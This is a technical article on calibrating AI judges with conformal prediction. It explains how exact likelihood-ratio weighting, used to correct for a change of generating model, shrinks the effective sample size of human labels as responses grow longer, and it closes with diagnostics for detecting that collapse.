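# Loss of effective sample size when an AI judge is recalibrated with likelihood ratios

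## How an AI judge is calibrated on one model's answers and used on another's

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the responses of other language models in place of a human. Developers use judges because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives the example of comparing a million pairs of responses, which is impractical for human annotators. A judge's verdict can differ from the human one, however, and the judge's confidence is a poor guide to how often the two agree. The paper tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, using the probability the model gave its preferred response as its confidence. The judge agreed with people on 72.4% of the pairs, and its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average, in the direction of overconfidence.

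To calibrate an AI judge, people label a modest sample of responses, and a simple procedure uses those labels to turn the judge's confidence into a threshold with a guarantee, for example that the verdicts passing the threshold include the human's at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for responses like the labelled ones, but developers fine-tune and replace their models, and the judge must then evaluate responses from a different source. Because a language model assigns a definite probability to every response it could write, this shift can be corrected exactly by weighting each labelled example in proportion to how much more or less likely the new model was to write it than the old one. The correction is valid, but on long responses it tends to put nearly all the weight on a handful of examples, so hundreds of labels can provide only as much information as a few.

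### From a confidence score to a set of verdicts

Suppose an AI judge reads a prompt x and a response y and estimates the probability that a human reviewer would give each verdict v, acceptable or unacceptable. Conformal calibration turns these probabilities into a set of verdicts that contains the human's with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. The system accepts the verdict if the set contains only one, and escalates the item to a human if it contains both. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) recommends a similar rule for judges that rate texts from one to five. It suggests proceeding when the set contains at most two ratings and considering a human label when it contains all five.

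The usual recipe is split conformal prediction, so named because the labels that set the threshold are separate from the data that went into building the judge. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general algorithm, which for this judge comes to four steps:

1. Fix the judge and a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate verdict fits the judge's output. One minus the judge's probability for that verdict will do.
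2. Collect a calibration set of n responses with human verdicts, and compute for each the score Sᵢ of the verdict the human actually gave.
3. Sort the scores and take as the threshold q the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new response, put into the set every verdict whose score is at most q.

With only two verdicts, a threshold below one half can leave the set empty. When that happens, the judge's favoured verdict is added, which can only raise the chance that the set includes the human's verdict.

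The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the new response comes from the same source as the labelled ones, and their order carries no information (the items are exchangeable). Then the new item's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and it falls among the lowest (1 − α)(n + 1) with probability at least 1 − α. Without ties, this probability exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1). The proof does not depend on the quality of the judge, although a bad judge produces large sets.

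The procedure needs a minimum number of labels. The rank in step 3 has to exist, so (1 − α)(n + 1) can be no larger than n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1. At α = 0.1 the minimum is nine labels, and the threshold is then the largest of the nine scores. With eight labels, the required rank is still nine, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite by convention. Every verdict then enters every set, and every item goes to a human. The guarantee still holds, because a set with all the verdicts always contains the correct one, but the judge no longer saves any work. The same convention matters a good deal when the labels have unequal weights.

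In practice, too, prediction sets can be valid but uninformative. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested nine conformal methods on judges that rate texts. When GPT-4o mini rated the consistency of summaries, one method produced intervals 0.69 points wide that contained the human rating 90.9% of the time. For solutions to school mathematics problems, they had only about 200 items and used half for calibration. Another method's intervals contained the human rating 95.7% of the time on this task, but they were 3.53 points wide on a scale that spans four points.

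### Two meanings of "covers 90%"

The probability 1 − α is an average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new response, so it guarantees marginal coverage. A user, however, has one calibration set and one threshold. Calibration-conditional coverage is the share of new responses for which that threshold gives a set containing the human's verdict. Angelopoulos and colleagues and *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) call this training-conditional coverage.

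If the items are independent, no scores are tied and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, the calibration-conditional coverage has a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). Nine labels at α = 0.1 therefore meet the marginal guarantee exactly, but about one calibration set in seven gives a true coverage below 80%. With 500 labels, the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points, so the conditional coverage is usually close to the marginal coverage. Using more than the minimum of nine labels therefore makes the coverage of any single threshold more reliable.

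### Certifying the accepted verdicts directly

Coverage is also measured over all items, whereas a user of the accepted verdicts needs the error rate among those verdicts. A set that holds both verdicts always includes the correct one, so every miss falls on an accepted item. If 40% of the items are accepted and α is 0.1, a quarter of the accepted verdicts could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

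Jung and colleagues calibrate the accepted verdicts instead. Their judge predicts which of two responses people prefer, but the method works equally well for a judge of single responses. The system accepts a verdict when the judge's confidence is at least λ, and it uses human labels to choose λ. For each λ it tries, it counts the labelled items that meet the threshold and how many of those verdicts disagree with the human label. It then uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper confidence limit on the true disagreement rate, which is the highest rate at which that few disagreements or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. The system starts with a strict λ, lowers it step by step while the limit stays at or below α, and keeps the last value that passed. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, humans then agree with at least 1 − α of the accepted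 verdicts. This guarantee is calibration-conditional, which is stronger than a marginal guarantee.

Using a confidence limit requires more labels. At α = δ = 0.1, the limit drops below 10% only once 22 labelled items clear the threshold with no disagreement, and a single disagreement raises the requirement to 38. The search has to begin at a threshold that enough labelled items clear, or it fails at the first step. Jung and colleagues used 500 labels and δ = 0.1 on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 85% agreement, their system accepted 63.2% of the items and met the target in 91.0% of the splits, close to the 90% that δ = 0.1 implies. When they chose the threshold from the raw disagreement rate, without a confidence limit, GPT-4 as the judge met the target in only 54.4% of the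 splits. Their full system passes a doubtful item from a cheap judge to a stronger one, and abstains only when no judge is confident enough. They also use "coverage" to mean the share of items accepted, which is a different quantity from the coverage of a conformal set.

The threshold search works well only if disagreement falls as confidence rises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that this relationship weakens when the judge must pick the best of many responses. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with twenty. They therefore use conformal calibration to cut the candidates to a shortlist, then apply the confidence threshold within it. Even when the ordering is poor, testing thresholds in a sequence fixed in advance keeps the error probability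 at or below δ, because the first unsafe threshold in the sequence passes its test with probability at most δ. However, a poor ordering makes the search stop early, so fewer items are accepted.

### A different model writes the responses

Both constructions require the new items to come from the same source as the labelled ones. A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy π0 wrote the responses that people labelled. The deployed policy π writes the responses that the judge must assess, and it may be a fine-tuned version of π0 or a later checkpoint from the same training run. *Range-GRPO* (2026) trains a language model on a judge's calibrated scores, so every update moves the responses further from the calibration data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested whether a calibration made on one base policy carried over to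 several others and found that it gave biased estimates for one of them. The drift is not always harmful. When Jung and colleagues tried their method on models absent from the calibration set, the guarantee still held.

A correction starts from the ratio of the two joint distributions. Let ρ(x) be the probability of a prompt and h(v | x, y) the probability that a human gives verdict v to response y. For any labelled item,

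[ρ(x) · π(y | x) · h(v | x, y)] / [ρ(x) · π0(y | x) · h(v | x, y)] = π(y | x) / π0(y | x) = w(x, y).

The prompt term cancels if users send the same mix of prompts to both models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also takes this step. The human term cancels if the human verdict on a given prompt and response does not depend on which model wrote the response. This leaves only the sequence ratio w.

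The condition on the human verdict is mild. Blind labelling mostly ensures it, and it fails mainly when reviewers can see the model's name or when the labelling guidelines change between the two rounds. It does not require the judge to be equally accurate on both models. If the judge often overrates long, confident answers and the deployed policy writes more of them, such answers in the calibration set get larger weights, and the judge's mistakes on them count for more. A correction that used only the judge's score would need the stronger assumption that a score of 0.8 means the same thing whichever model wrote the response.

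The ratio is also exactly computable, which is rare. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has an explicit probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of these, so

w(x, y) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π0(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

Running each model once over the stored text gives every factor in the likelihood ratio. The probabilities must be those of the actual sampling procedure, including temperature, and the two models should divide text into the same tokens. π0 must also give some probability to every response that π can produce. This condition fails if the reference policy's sampler cut off unlikely tokens, because the calibration set then contains no responses with those tokens. If each item is a pair of responses drawn independently from the new model, w is the product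 of two such ratios.

In most other uses of the method, somebody has to estimate the ratio, and any error in the estimate carries over to the guarantee. *CS-WCP* (2026), which deals with judges whose mix of incoming traffic changes, notes that the standard weighted method is exactly valid only when the ratio is known. The ratio between two language models is known when their probabilities can be inspected.

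### The weighted threshold

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to put such a ratio into the conformal recipe. In the unweighted version each calibration score carries a mass of 1/(n + 1), and the remaining 1/(n + 1) belongs to the new item, whose score nobody knows and which therefore sits at infinity, the worst case. The weighted version changes only the masses. Write wᵢ for the ratio of calibration item i and wₙ₊₁ for that of the new response:

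pᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + wₙ₊₁), and p∞ = wₙ₊₁ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + wₙ₊₁).

The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative sum of the masses pᵢ reaches 1 − α. It depends on wₙ₊₁, so each new response gets its own threshold. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change it.

If the n + 1 items were shuffled together without the labels "calibration" and "new", and all of them came from π0, each would be equally likely to be the new one. If the new item came from π and the rest from π0, the chance that it is item i is proportional to wᵢ, the ratio of that item's likelihood under π to its likelihood under π0. The weighted masses equal these chances, so the new item's score behaves like a draw from the weighted list. This restores the guarantee that marginal coverage is at least 1 − α.

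The minimum of nine labels has a weighted counterpart. The threshold is finite only if p∞ is at most α, that is, if

w₁ + … + wₙ ≥ (1/α − 1) · wₙ₊₁.

At α = 0.1, the calibration weights must add up to at least nine times the weight of the new response. The binomial limit in *Trust or Escalate* cannot be used unchanged here, because a weighted total of disagreements is not a count.

Experiments with exact weights agree with the theory. Tibshirani and colleagues used measurements of aerofoil noise, drew test points unevenly to create a known shift, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary calibration at a nominal 90% covered 90.2% of the unshifted test points and 82.2% of the shifted ones; exact weights raised the latter to 90.8%. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested predictions of robot movements under a shift that lowered ordinary coverage to 55.0%, and exact weights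 raised it to 91.0%. These figures are averages, and in the aerofoil experiment coverage varied more between individual splits with weights than it had without a shift.

An example with ten labels shows where the scatter comes from. It uses α = 0.2 because at 0.1, with ten labels, only the largest score could be chosen. The new response has weight 1, and the example compares two sets of calibration weights that each add up to 10. Every label has weight 1 in the first set, while in the second the label for item 3 has weight 9.1 and the other nine have weight 0.1 each.

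| Item | Score | Accumulated mass, equal weights | Accumulated mass, item 3 dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.182 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.273 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.364 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.455 | 0.864 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.545 | 0.873 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.636 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.727 | 0.891 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| New response | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

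With equal weights, the cumulative weight passes 0.8 at item 9, so the threshold is 0.66. The set includes any verdict to which the judge gives a probability of at least 0.34. If the judge gives a response a 60% probability of being acceptable and a 40% probability of being unacceptable, the set includes both verdicts and the response goes to a human.

When item 3 has the dominant weight, the cumulative mass passes 0.8 at that item, and the threshold is 0.12. Neither verdict on the 60/40 response now qualifies, so the system includes the judge's favoured verdict by default and accepts the response, as it does every other response. If item 10, where the judge was badly wrong, had received the large weight instead, the threshold would have been 0.81 and most doubtful responses would have gone to a human. In each case the threshold equals the score of the item with the large weight, and the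 other nine labels don't affect it. Marginal coverage still holds because lucky and unlucky draws balance out over many calibration sets, but the user has only one set.

The new response can also be the one with the large weight, and often is, because it comes from π and w is large where π's probability is concentrated. If its weight in the second set is 9.1, its mass at infinity is 9.1/19.1, or 48%, far above α. The threshold is then infinite, so the item goes to a human however confident the judge is.

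A small change in the model can produce a weight of 9.1. In a 200-token response, that weight means the deployed policy gave each token, on average, 1.1% more probability than the reference policy did.

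## Why exact probability ratios lose effective samples as responses grow longer

In the ten-label example, one label, with a weight of 9.1, determined the threshold, and the other nine had almost no influence. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size (ESS), the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. For those ten labels, the ESS is 1.2. Because the sequence ratio is a product over tokens, the ESS formula also predicts how fast the loss grows with response length.

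### The variance of a weighted share

Fix a threshold t, and let Zᵢ equal 1 if the score of labelled item i is at most t and 0 otherwise. The weighted share of ones,

F̂ = (w₁Z₁ + … + wₙZₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

estimates F, the coverage that t would give on the deployed policy's responses. Weighted calibration picks its threshold from this share, apart from the mass it sets aside for the new response, so an imprecise share means an unreliable threshold.

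Treat the weights as fixed numbers, and suppose that the Zᵢ are independent and have the same variance v. The variance of F̂ is then v · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². With m equally weighted labels it would be v/m. The two agree when

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

and this m is the ESS. Ten equal weights give 10. One weight of 9.1 and nine of 0.1 give 100/82.9, which is 1.2.

To predict the ESS before seeing any weights, replace the sums with averages. Under the reference policy w averages 1, because adding up π0 · (π/π0) over all responses gives the total probability of π. Write K² for the average of w² under the reference policy. With many labels, Σwᵢ is close to n and Σwᵢ² is close to nK², so

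ESS ≈ n² / (nK²) = n/K².

K² − 1 is the variance of w, which is also the chi-square divergence of π from π0. The logarithm of K² is the Rényi divergence of order 2, written D2, so ESS ≈ n · exp(−D2). K² is also the average weight of responses generated by the deployed policy, because π0 · w² equals π · w. If that average is 50, then 1,000 labels from the reference policy give an effective sample size of about 20.

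Kong derived the formula, n/(1 + variance of w), in a 1992 technical report. Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to a missing-data problem in 1994 and acknowledged that the neglected terms were not guaranteed to be small. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) filled in the derivation in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. They found no published article with the last step, from n/K² to the version in the observed weights, although by their estimate thousands of publications use the ESS. Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula a popular heuristic and attribute the wider scatter of coverage in their aerofoil experiment to the reduced sample size. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024) also say that weighting makes coverage more variable, in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*.

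The weak point of the derivation is its assumption that every Zᵢ has the same variance whatever its weight. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* gives the exact large-sample variance of F̂, which is the average of w(Z − F)² under the deployed policy, divided by n. If w and Z are uncorrelated under the deployed policy, this equals K²F(1 − F)/n, and n/K² is right. Otherwise the true ESS depends on whether the large weights fall on hits or misses. At 90% coverage, (Z − F)² is 0.81 for a miss and 0.01 for a hit, so the true ESS can be as little as a ninth of n/K² if the large weights fall on misses, and up to nine times n/K² if they fall on hits. Elvira and colleagues consider the formula hardly even a reasonable approximation for this kind of reason. Their criticism is fair for anyone choosing between 200 and 400 labels, but on long responses K² changes by many factors of nine,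 which is much larger than this error.

### How the loss multiplies from token to token

Call the prompt and the tokens written so far a history. At each history h the two models have two distributions for the next token, with a chi-square divergence of their own, χ²(h). The squared ratio for the next token averages 1 + χ²(h) under the reference policy. Let wₜ be the product of the first t ratios. The history already fixes wₜ₋₁, so

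mean of wₜ² = mean of [wₜ₋₁² · (1 + χ²(hₜ))].

If χ²(h) is at least c at every history, each token multiplies the mean of w² by at least 1 + c. After T tokens,

K² ≥ (1 + c)^T.

If χ²(h) is at most C at every history, the same argument gives K² ≤ (1 + C)^T. The argument does not require tokens to be independent, so it applies to text, where they never are.

The condition must hold at every history, so an average value of χ² is not enough. The recursion weights each history by wₜ₋₁², which gives the most weight to histories that are much more likely under the deployed policy than under the reference policy. Two models can be nearly identical on ordinary text and still have a large K² because they differ on a few such histories.

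The models may differ in when they stop, so the end-of-response symbol has to count as a token with its own ratio. If the reference policy ends its response at some point with probability 0.6 and the deployed policy does so with probability 0.3, a response that ends there needs a factor of 0.5, which a product over the visible words alone would omit. All factors after the symbol equal 1 because the response has ended. If every response has between T₁ and T₂ tokens, K² lies between (1 + c)^T₁ and (1 + C)^T₂.

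The table assumes 1,000 labels and a divergence of c = 0.01 at every token. This is a small change, equal to the divergence when the reference policy gives two words 50% each and the deployed policy gives them 55% and 45%. Raising a rare word's probability from 1% to 2% produces almost the same divergence.

| Tokens in the response | K² | ESS of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 370 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 137 |
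| 500 | 145 | 7 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 | 0.05 (nominal) |

At this rate the ESS halves every 70 tokens and falls to 1 at about 700. A developer who doubles the labelling budget can therefore keep the same ESS on responses that are 70 tokens longer. For 1,000-token responses, the developer would need about 2.1 million labels on the reference policy's responses to match the precision of 100 labels on the deployed policy's own. The factor of nine from the previous section corresponds to about 220 tokens.

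An ESS of 0.05 can't be taken literally. Elvira and colleagues point out that ESS computed from the observed weights is never below 1. An ESS of 0.05 would also imply a variance of 1.8 at 90% coverage, but a share between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The figure does show that 1,000 labels are far too few for the approximation behind n/K² to hold.

When the judge compares two independent responses to the same prompt, the K² for that prompt is squared, so a pair of 500-token responses reduces the effective sample size as much as one 1,000-token response. When response lengths vary, the long responses account for most of K². If half the responses have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, K² is the average of 2.7 and 21,000, or about 10,500, even though the labels on the short responses are still usable.

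### The 1,000-token case in detail

Take a response of 1,000 tokens in which each token is the choice between two words just described, 50/50 for the reference policy and 55/45 for the deployed one. The logarithm of w is a sum of 1,000 terms, each either log 1.1 or log 0.9. Its distribution is close to normal, with these values:

- under the reference policy, log w has mean −5 and variance 10;
- under the deployed policy, log w has mean +5 and variance 10.

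If log w is normal and w averages 1 under π0, the mean of log w is minus half its variance under π0 and plus half its variance under the deployed policy π. The mean under π is the KL divergence, here 5 nats (units of natural logarithm). The normal approximation gives K² = exp(10), or about 22,000, compared with the exact value of 21,000.

With these numbers, the median labelled response has a weight of 0.007, while the median response from the deployed policy has a weight of 148. Half of the deployed policy's responses have weights above 148, but only 0.08% of the reference policy's do. A calibration set of 1,000 labels therefore contains 0.8 such responses on average, and 46% of sets that size contain none.

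K² depends on even rarer responses. Half of its value comes from responses with a weight above 3.3 million. The deployed policy produces these about once in 1,300 responses and the reference policy about once in eight billion, so no calibration set will contain any.

This is why a central limit argument does not by itself control K². The central limit theorem describes a sum within a few standard deviations of its mean, but the responses that make up K² lie around 6.3 standard deviations above the mean of log w. This distance grows with the square root of the length, so the theorem doesn't cover these responses at longer lengths either. The error can be large, as in a rare-word change where the deployed policy raises one word from 1% to 2% at each of 1,000 tokens. Log w is again a sum of many independent terms, and the central limit theorem applies to it as well as before. Under the reference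 policy, log w has mean −3.1 and variance 4.9. A normal distribution with those values would make the average of w² equal to 35, while the true value is about 23,000.

The normal approximation works in the 55/45 case because every factor is close to 1. It is reasonably accurate when drift is small and even, but inaccurate when the deployed policy has developed some rare behaviors. The token-by-token bound is correct in both cases.

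### How many labels are enough: exp(KL) or K²?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that K², the scale used so far, is often the wrong one. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution from weighted draws from another. They show that under fairly general conditions the required sample size is close to exp(KL), and that a calculation from the variance often gives a far larger number. One of their examples, a series of N coin flips whose probability of heads changes from p to r, has the same structure as the case above. With N = 1,000, p = 0.5 and r = 0.55, their formula gives exp(KL) of about 150, while the variance-based formula gives 21,000.

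A developer with 1,000 labels would like to know which number applies, since 1,000 is comfortably above one and hopelessly below the other.

The theorem itself is more careful than the headline. Let n = exp(KL + t). The average error is then at most a constant times

e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P(log w > KL + t/2),

where P is the probability under the deployed policy. The second term is small only if t is well above the typical spread of log w. In the 1,000-token case the spread is 3.2, so each standard deviation of safety margin multiplies the sample size by e^3.2, or about 24. If one simply puts the numbers into the bound, it guarantees an error below 0.16 only at nearly two billion labels, which is far more than K² would ask for. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that their bounds may not be tight and that they didn't try to make them useful to practitioners. The result locates the transition from failure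 to success on a logarithmic scale. It does not certify 150 labels, or 1,000.

Conversely, with n = exp(KL − t), and t again large compared with the spread, the estimate most likely fails. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove this separately for weights divided by their own total, which weighted calibration uses. Their worst case is a quantity that equals 1 on responses with a low ratio and 0 on the rest. The sample contains only low-ratio responses, so the estimate is exactly 1, whatever the true value. A judge would produce this pattern if it agreed with people on everything except the responses the deployed policy has newly learned to write.

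Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, for a series of problems in which the distributions and the sample size n change together, the estimate converges to the truth if and only if w/n tends to zero in probability, where w is the weight of a draw from the target distribution. For a judge, the target is the deployed policy, so the condition concerns the weights of the responses the judge will see in deployment. It does not include the KL divergence or K².

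The reference policy writes responses with w above n less than 1/n times as often as the deployed policy does. A sample of n labels therefore contains, on average, fewer than one of these responses, and usually none, so that part of the deployed policy's output goes unrepresented. In the 1,000-token case, the size of that part is as follows.

| Labels | Share of the deployed policy's probability on responses with w above the number of labels |
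|---|---|
| 150, about exp(KL) | 50% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 8,500 | 10% |
| 22,000, about K² | 6% |
| 230,000 | 1% |

With exp(KL) labels, the sample covers only half of the deployed policy's distribution. That makes exp(KL) a natural midpoint for a transition, but it is too few labels for calibration. With K² labels, the sample covers most of the distribution, although the formula n/K² still gives an ESS of 1.

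A judge could be wrong on exactly those responses with w above 1,000 and right on all others. Its true error rate on the deployed policy would be 27%, yet 92% of calibration sets with 1,000 labels would contain no such response and so show no errors. The mass at infinity in the weighted conformal threshold protects against this by sending most such responses to a human. A developer who computed only a weighted error rate would not have this protection.

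K² governs the squared error averaged over all calibration sets, including the rare one that contains a response with a weight in the millions, while exp(KL) is roughly the sample size at which a typical calibration set starts to resemble the deployed policy. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. It finds that the necessary sample size is near the chi-square divergence for one class of estimated quantities, and near exp(KL) for another class when the chi-square divergence is infinite.

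Exp(KL) can never exceed K², since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large, because squaring lets rare, huge weights dominate while taking logarithms dampens them. Suppose the deployed policy answers one response in a thousand with a fixed disclaimer that the reference policy would write with probability 10⁻¹², and the two policies otherwise behave alike. The disclaimer has a weight of a billion, so K² is about a million, but the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. The formula n/K² then gives 1,000 labels an effective sample size of 0.001. This is far too pessimistic, because a developer's calibration set would likely contain no disclaimers and still represent the other 99.9% of responses well.

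When drift is spread evenly over the tokens instead of coming from a single rare habit, log w is roughly normal, K² equals exp(2·KL), and both scales grow exponentially with length. At c = 0.01, the sample size implied by K² doubles every 70 tokens, and the one implied by exp(KL) doubles every 140. Using exp(KL) therefore doubles the response length that a given sample size can support, before allowing for the spread of log w, but the required sample size still grows exponentially. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves that the error shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of n if and only if K² is finite. K² is always finite for a language model with a cap on length, whose tokens the reference policy can all produce, but the usual rate may set in only at sample sizes too large to collect.

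### The same collapse in weather forecasting

Meteorologists encountered this problem earlier with particle filters, which track a changing system, such as the atmosphere, using a collection of simulated states. When new observations arrive, the filter weights each state by their probability given that state. If the observations have many separate components, the logarithm of the weight is a sum over components, much as log w is a sum over tokens.

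Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, studied the largest weight as a share of the total. In their simulations, the number of states grew as the dimension to the power 2.5, reaching 100,000 at 100 dimensions, and the largest share still moved towards 1. They proved that this share converges to 1 unless the number of states grows exponentially in a power of the dimension. In their general proof that power is only the cube root because, as described above, the normal approximation it relies on holds only over a limited range of deviations.

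In a companion paper, *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) obtained a sharper rate for Gaussian systems. When the variance V of the log-weights is much larger than log n, the other weights add up to about √(2 log n / V) times the largest. With 1,000 labels and V = 100, which corresponds to 10,000 tokens at c = 0.01, this ratio is 0.37, so one label would typically have more weight than the other 999 combined. They also note that raising every weight to a fixed power between 0 and 1, a common remedy, does not prevent the collapse.

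Bickel and colleagues show that weight collapse depends on an effective dimension, the sum of each component's contribution to the variation in the weights. If this sum stays bounded as components are added, the weights do not collapse. If the contribution of component j shrinks as 1/j, the sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, and collapse is very slow.

These theorems assume Gaussian systems or independent components, so they don't apply directly to text. The bound on K² allows for dependence between tokens but gives no direct information about the share of the largest weight. Both the theorems and the bound depend on the running total.

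### Long responses with little cumulative drift

The bound (1 + c)^T assumes the same c at every position. If each position t has its own lower limit cₜ, the bound becomes the product of the factors 1 + cₜ. Positions where the two models agree contribute a factor of 1, so a longer response raises the bound only if the models diverge at the added positions.

Suppose the deployed policy opens its answers differently from the reference policy, but then continues any given text exactly as the reference policy would. If the divergence is 0.1 at each of the first ten tokens and zero afterwards, K² is 2.6 and 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of 385, whether the response has 50 tokens or 5,000. A divergence of 0.001 at each of a thousand tokens gives a similar K² of 2.7.

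Short responses can also have a low ESS. Consider prompts on which the reference policy refuses 1% of the time and the deployed policy 50% of the time, and suppose the first token decides between refusing and complying. That one token gives K² = 25, as much as 325 tokens at c = 0.01. Fine-tuning may also change more than openings or refusals, and how real models drift has to be measured.

Best-of-N selection is the cleanest example of a policy whose divergence has a ceiling. The system draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model, and delivers the one with the highest score. Let u be the rank of a response's score among the reference policy's responses to that prompt, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below u with probability u^N, so the best one has density N·u^(N−1), while an ordinary draw has density 1. The ratio between them is the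 weight:

w = N·u^(N−1).

The weight is therefore never more than N. Averaging its square over u from 0 to 1 gives

K² = N² / (2N − 1),

which for N = 16 is 256/31, or 8.3. A thousand labels are then worth about 121, and the number of tokens does not enter the calculation anywhere. For large N, K² is about N/2, and it would take best-of-42,000 to do as much damage as 1,000 tokens at c = 0.01. The KL divergence for N = 16 is log 16 − 15/16, or 1.8 nats, and exp(KL) is 6.3, so here the two scales nearly agree.

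Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives these divergences as upper bounds and shows that the KL bound is exact when the scores are continuous and no two responses share one. Real responses are discrete, but *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that this makes little difference, because there are many possible responses and each has a very low probability. When only a few answers are possible, the formulas overstate the shift. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that, in small examples, the exact KL divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. K² behaves the same way. If the top-scoring answer has a probability of one half under the reference policy, K² cannot exceed 2 for any N.

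A K² of 8.3 at any length is consistent with exponential growth, because the growth bound applies only when the divergence is at least c at every history. Best-of-N selection cannot maintain such a divergence as responses grow longer. With N = 16, a divergence of 0.01 at every token would bring K² to 8.3 after 212 tokens, so in a longer response there must be histories where the next-token distributions diverge by less than 0.01.

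Reinforcement learning with a KL limit is a similar case, at least in theory. Mroueh writes the standard problem as maximising the reward while keeping the whole response's KL divergence below a budget Δ. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under π0 by the exponential of its scaled reward and then normalises, so w depends on the response only through its reward. If the rewards for each prompt are roughly normal under the reference policy, so is log w, and using the full budget on each prompt gives K² = exp(2Δ) regardless of length. A budget of 1 nat leaves 135 effective labels out of 1,000, and a budget of 5 nats gives the same result as the 1,000-token case above. The budget limits K² only because rewards are assumed to be roughly normal. The disclaimer example would satisfy a KL budget of 0.02 nats with a K² of a million.

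Under best-of-N selection, the weight w is at most N. The rank u determines w, and a developer can estimate u by scoring extra responses from the reference policy. Developers also fine-tune models to imitate the output of best-of-N selection, which takes less compute than drawing N responses for each prompt. The fine-tuned model's token probabilities each have a small error, and w is again a product of 1,000 ratios, so it can exceed N.

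## How to tell that the effective sample has collapsed

Most fine-tuned models, including those trained to imitate best-of-N selection, have no known upper bound on their likelihood-ratio weights, so a developer has to measure how much of the calibration set is still usable. This is hard for long responses, because K² depends on weights too rare to appear in any calibration set. The most common diagnostics use only the weights that did appear, so they can look fine even when the effective sample has collapsed. Fresh responses from the deployed policy are a better guide and need no human labels.

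### Three measures of concentration

The sample ESS is (Σw)²/Σw², which requires only the n observed weights. If the weights are reliable, an ESS of m gives the same precision as m equally weighted labels. At 90% coverage, an ESS of 100 implies a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in the calibration-conditional coverage, and an ESS of 30 implies 5 points. An ESS near 1/α − 1, which is 9 at α = 0.1, is too low for a dependable threshold.

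The largest weight's share of the total is easier to interpret. Its reciprocal is the average number of labels left after rejection sampling, which turns weighted labels into equally weighted ones by keeping each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. *Inference with finite time series II* (2025) gives this average as Σw divided by the largest weight. A share above α, the error allowance, is a reasonable cause for concern, because moving that one label's score across the threshold then changes the estimated coverage by more than α.

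The entropy-based ESS is exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is label i's share of the total weight. Like the sample ESS, it ranges from 1 to n, and it is never lower than the sample ESS. With enough labels it approaches n/exp(KL), whereas the sample ESS approaches n/K². It has no natural cut-off because it doesn't correspond to a variance. Elvira and colleagues show that the sample ESS also measures distance from equal weights, since 1/ESS − 1/n is the squared distance between the observed shares and equal ones. They warn that measures built on other distances share several of its defects.

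### A collapsed set that looks usable

The 1,000-token case, where n/K² is 0.05 for 1,000 labels, shows the main defect. The table's middle column describes a typical calibration set, in which the largest weight, the second largest and so on each have their median value. The last column describes the same set with its highest-weight response, which has a weight of 167, replaced by one with a weight of 3,600. One in six of the deployed policy's responses has a weight of at least 3,600, but only about one calibration set in 60 contains such a response.

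| Diagnostic | Typical set | Same set with one weight of 3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample ESS | 10 | 1.3 |
| Entropy-based ESS | 30 | 2.2 |
| Largest weight's share | 27% | 89% |
| Mean of w | 0.61 | 4.0 |
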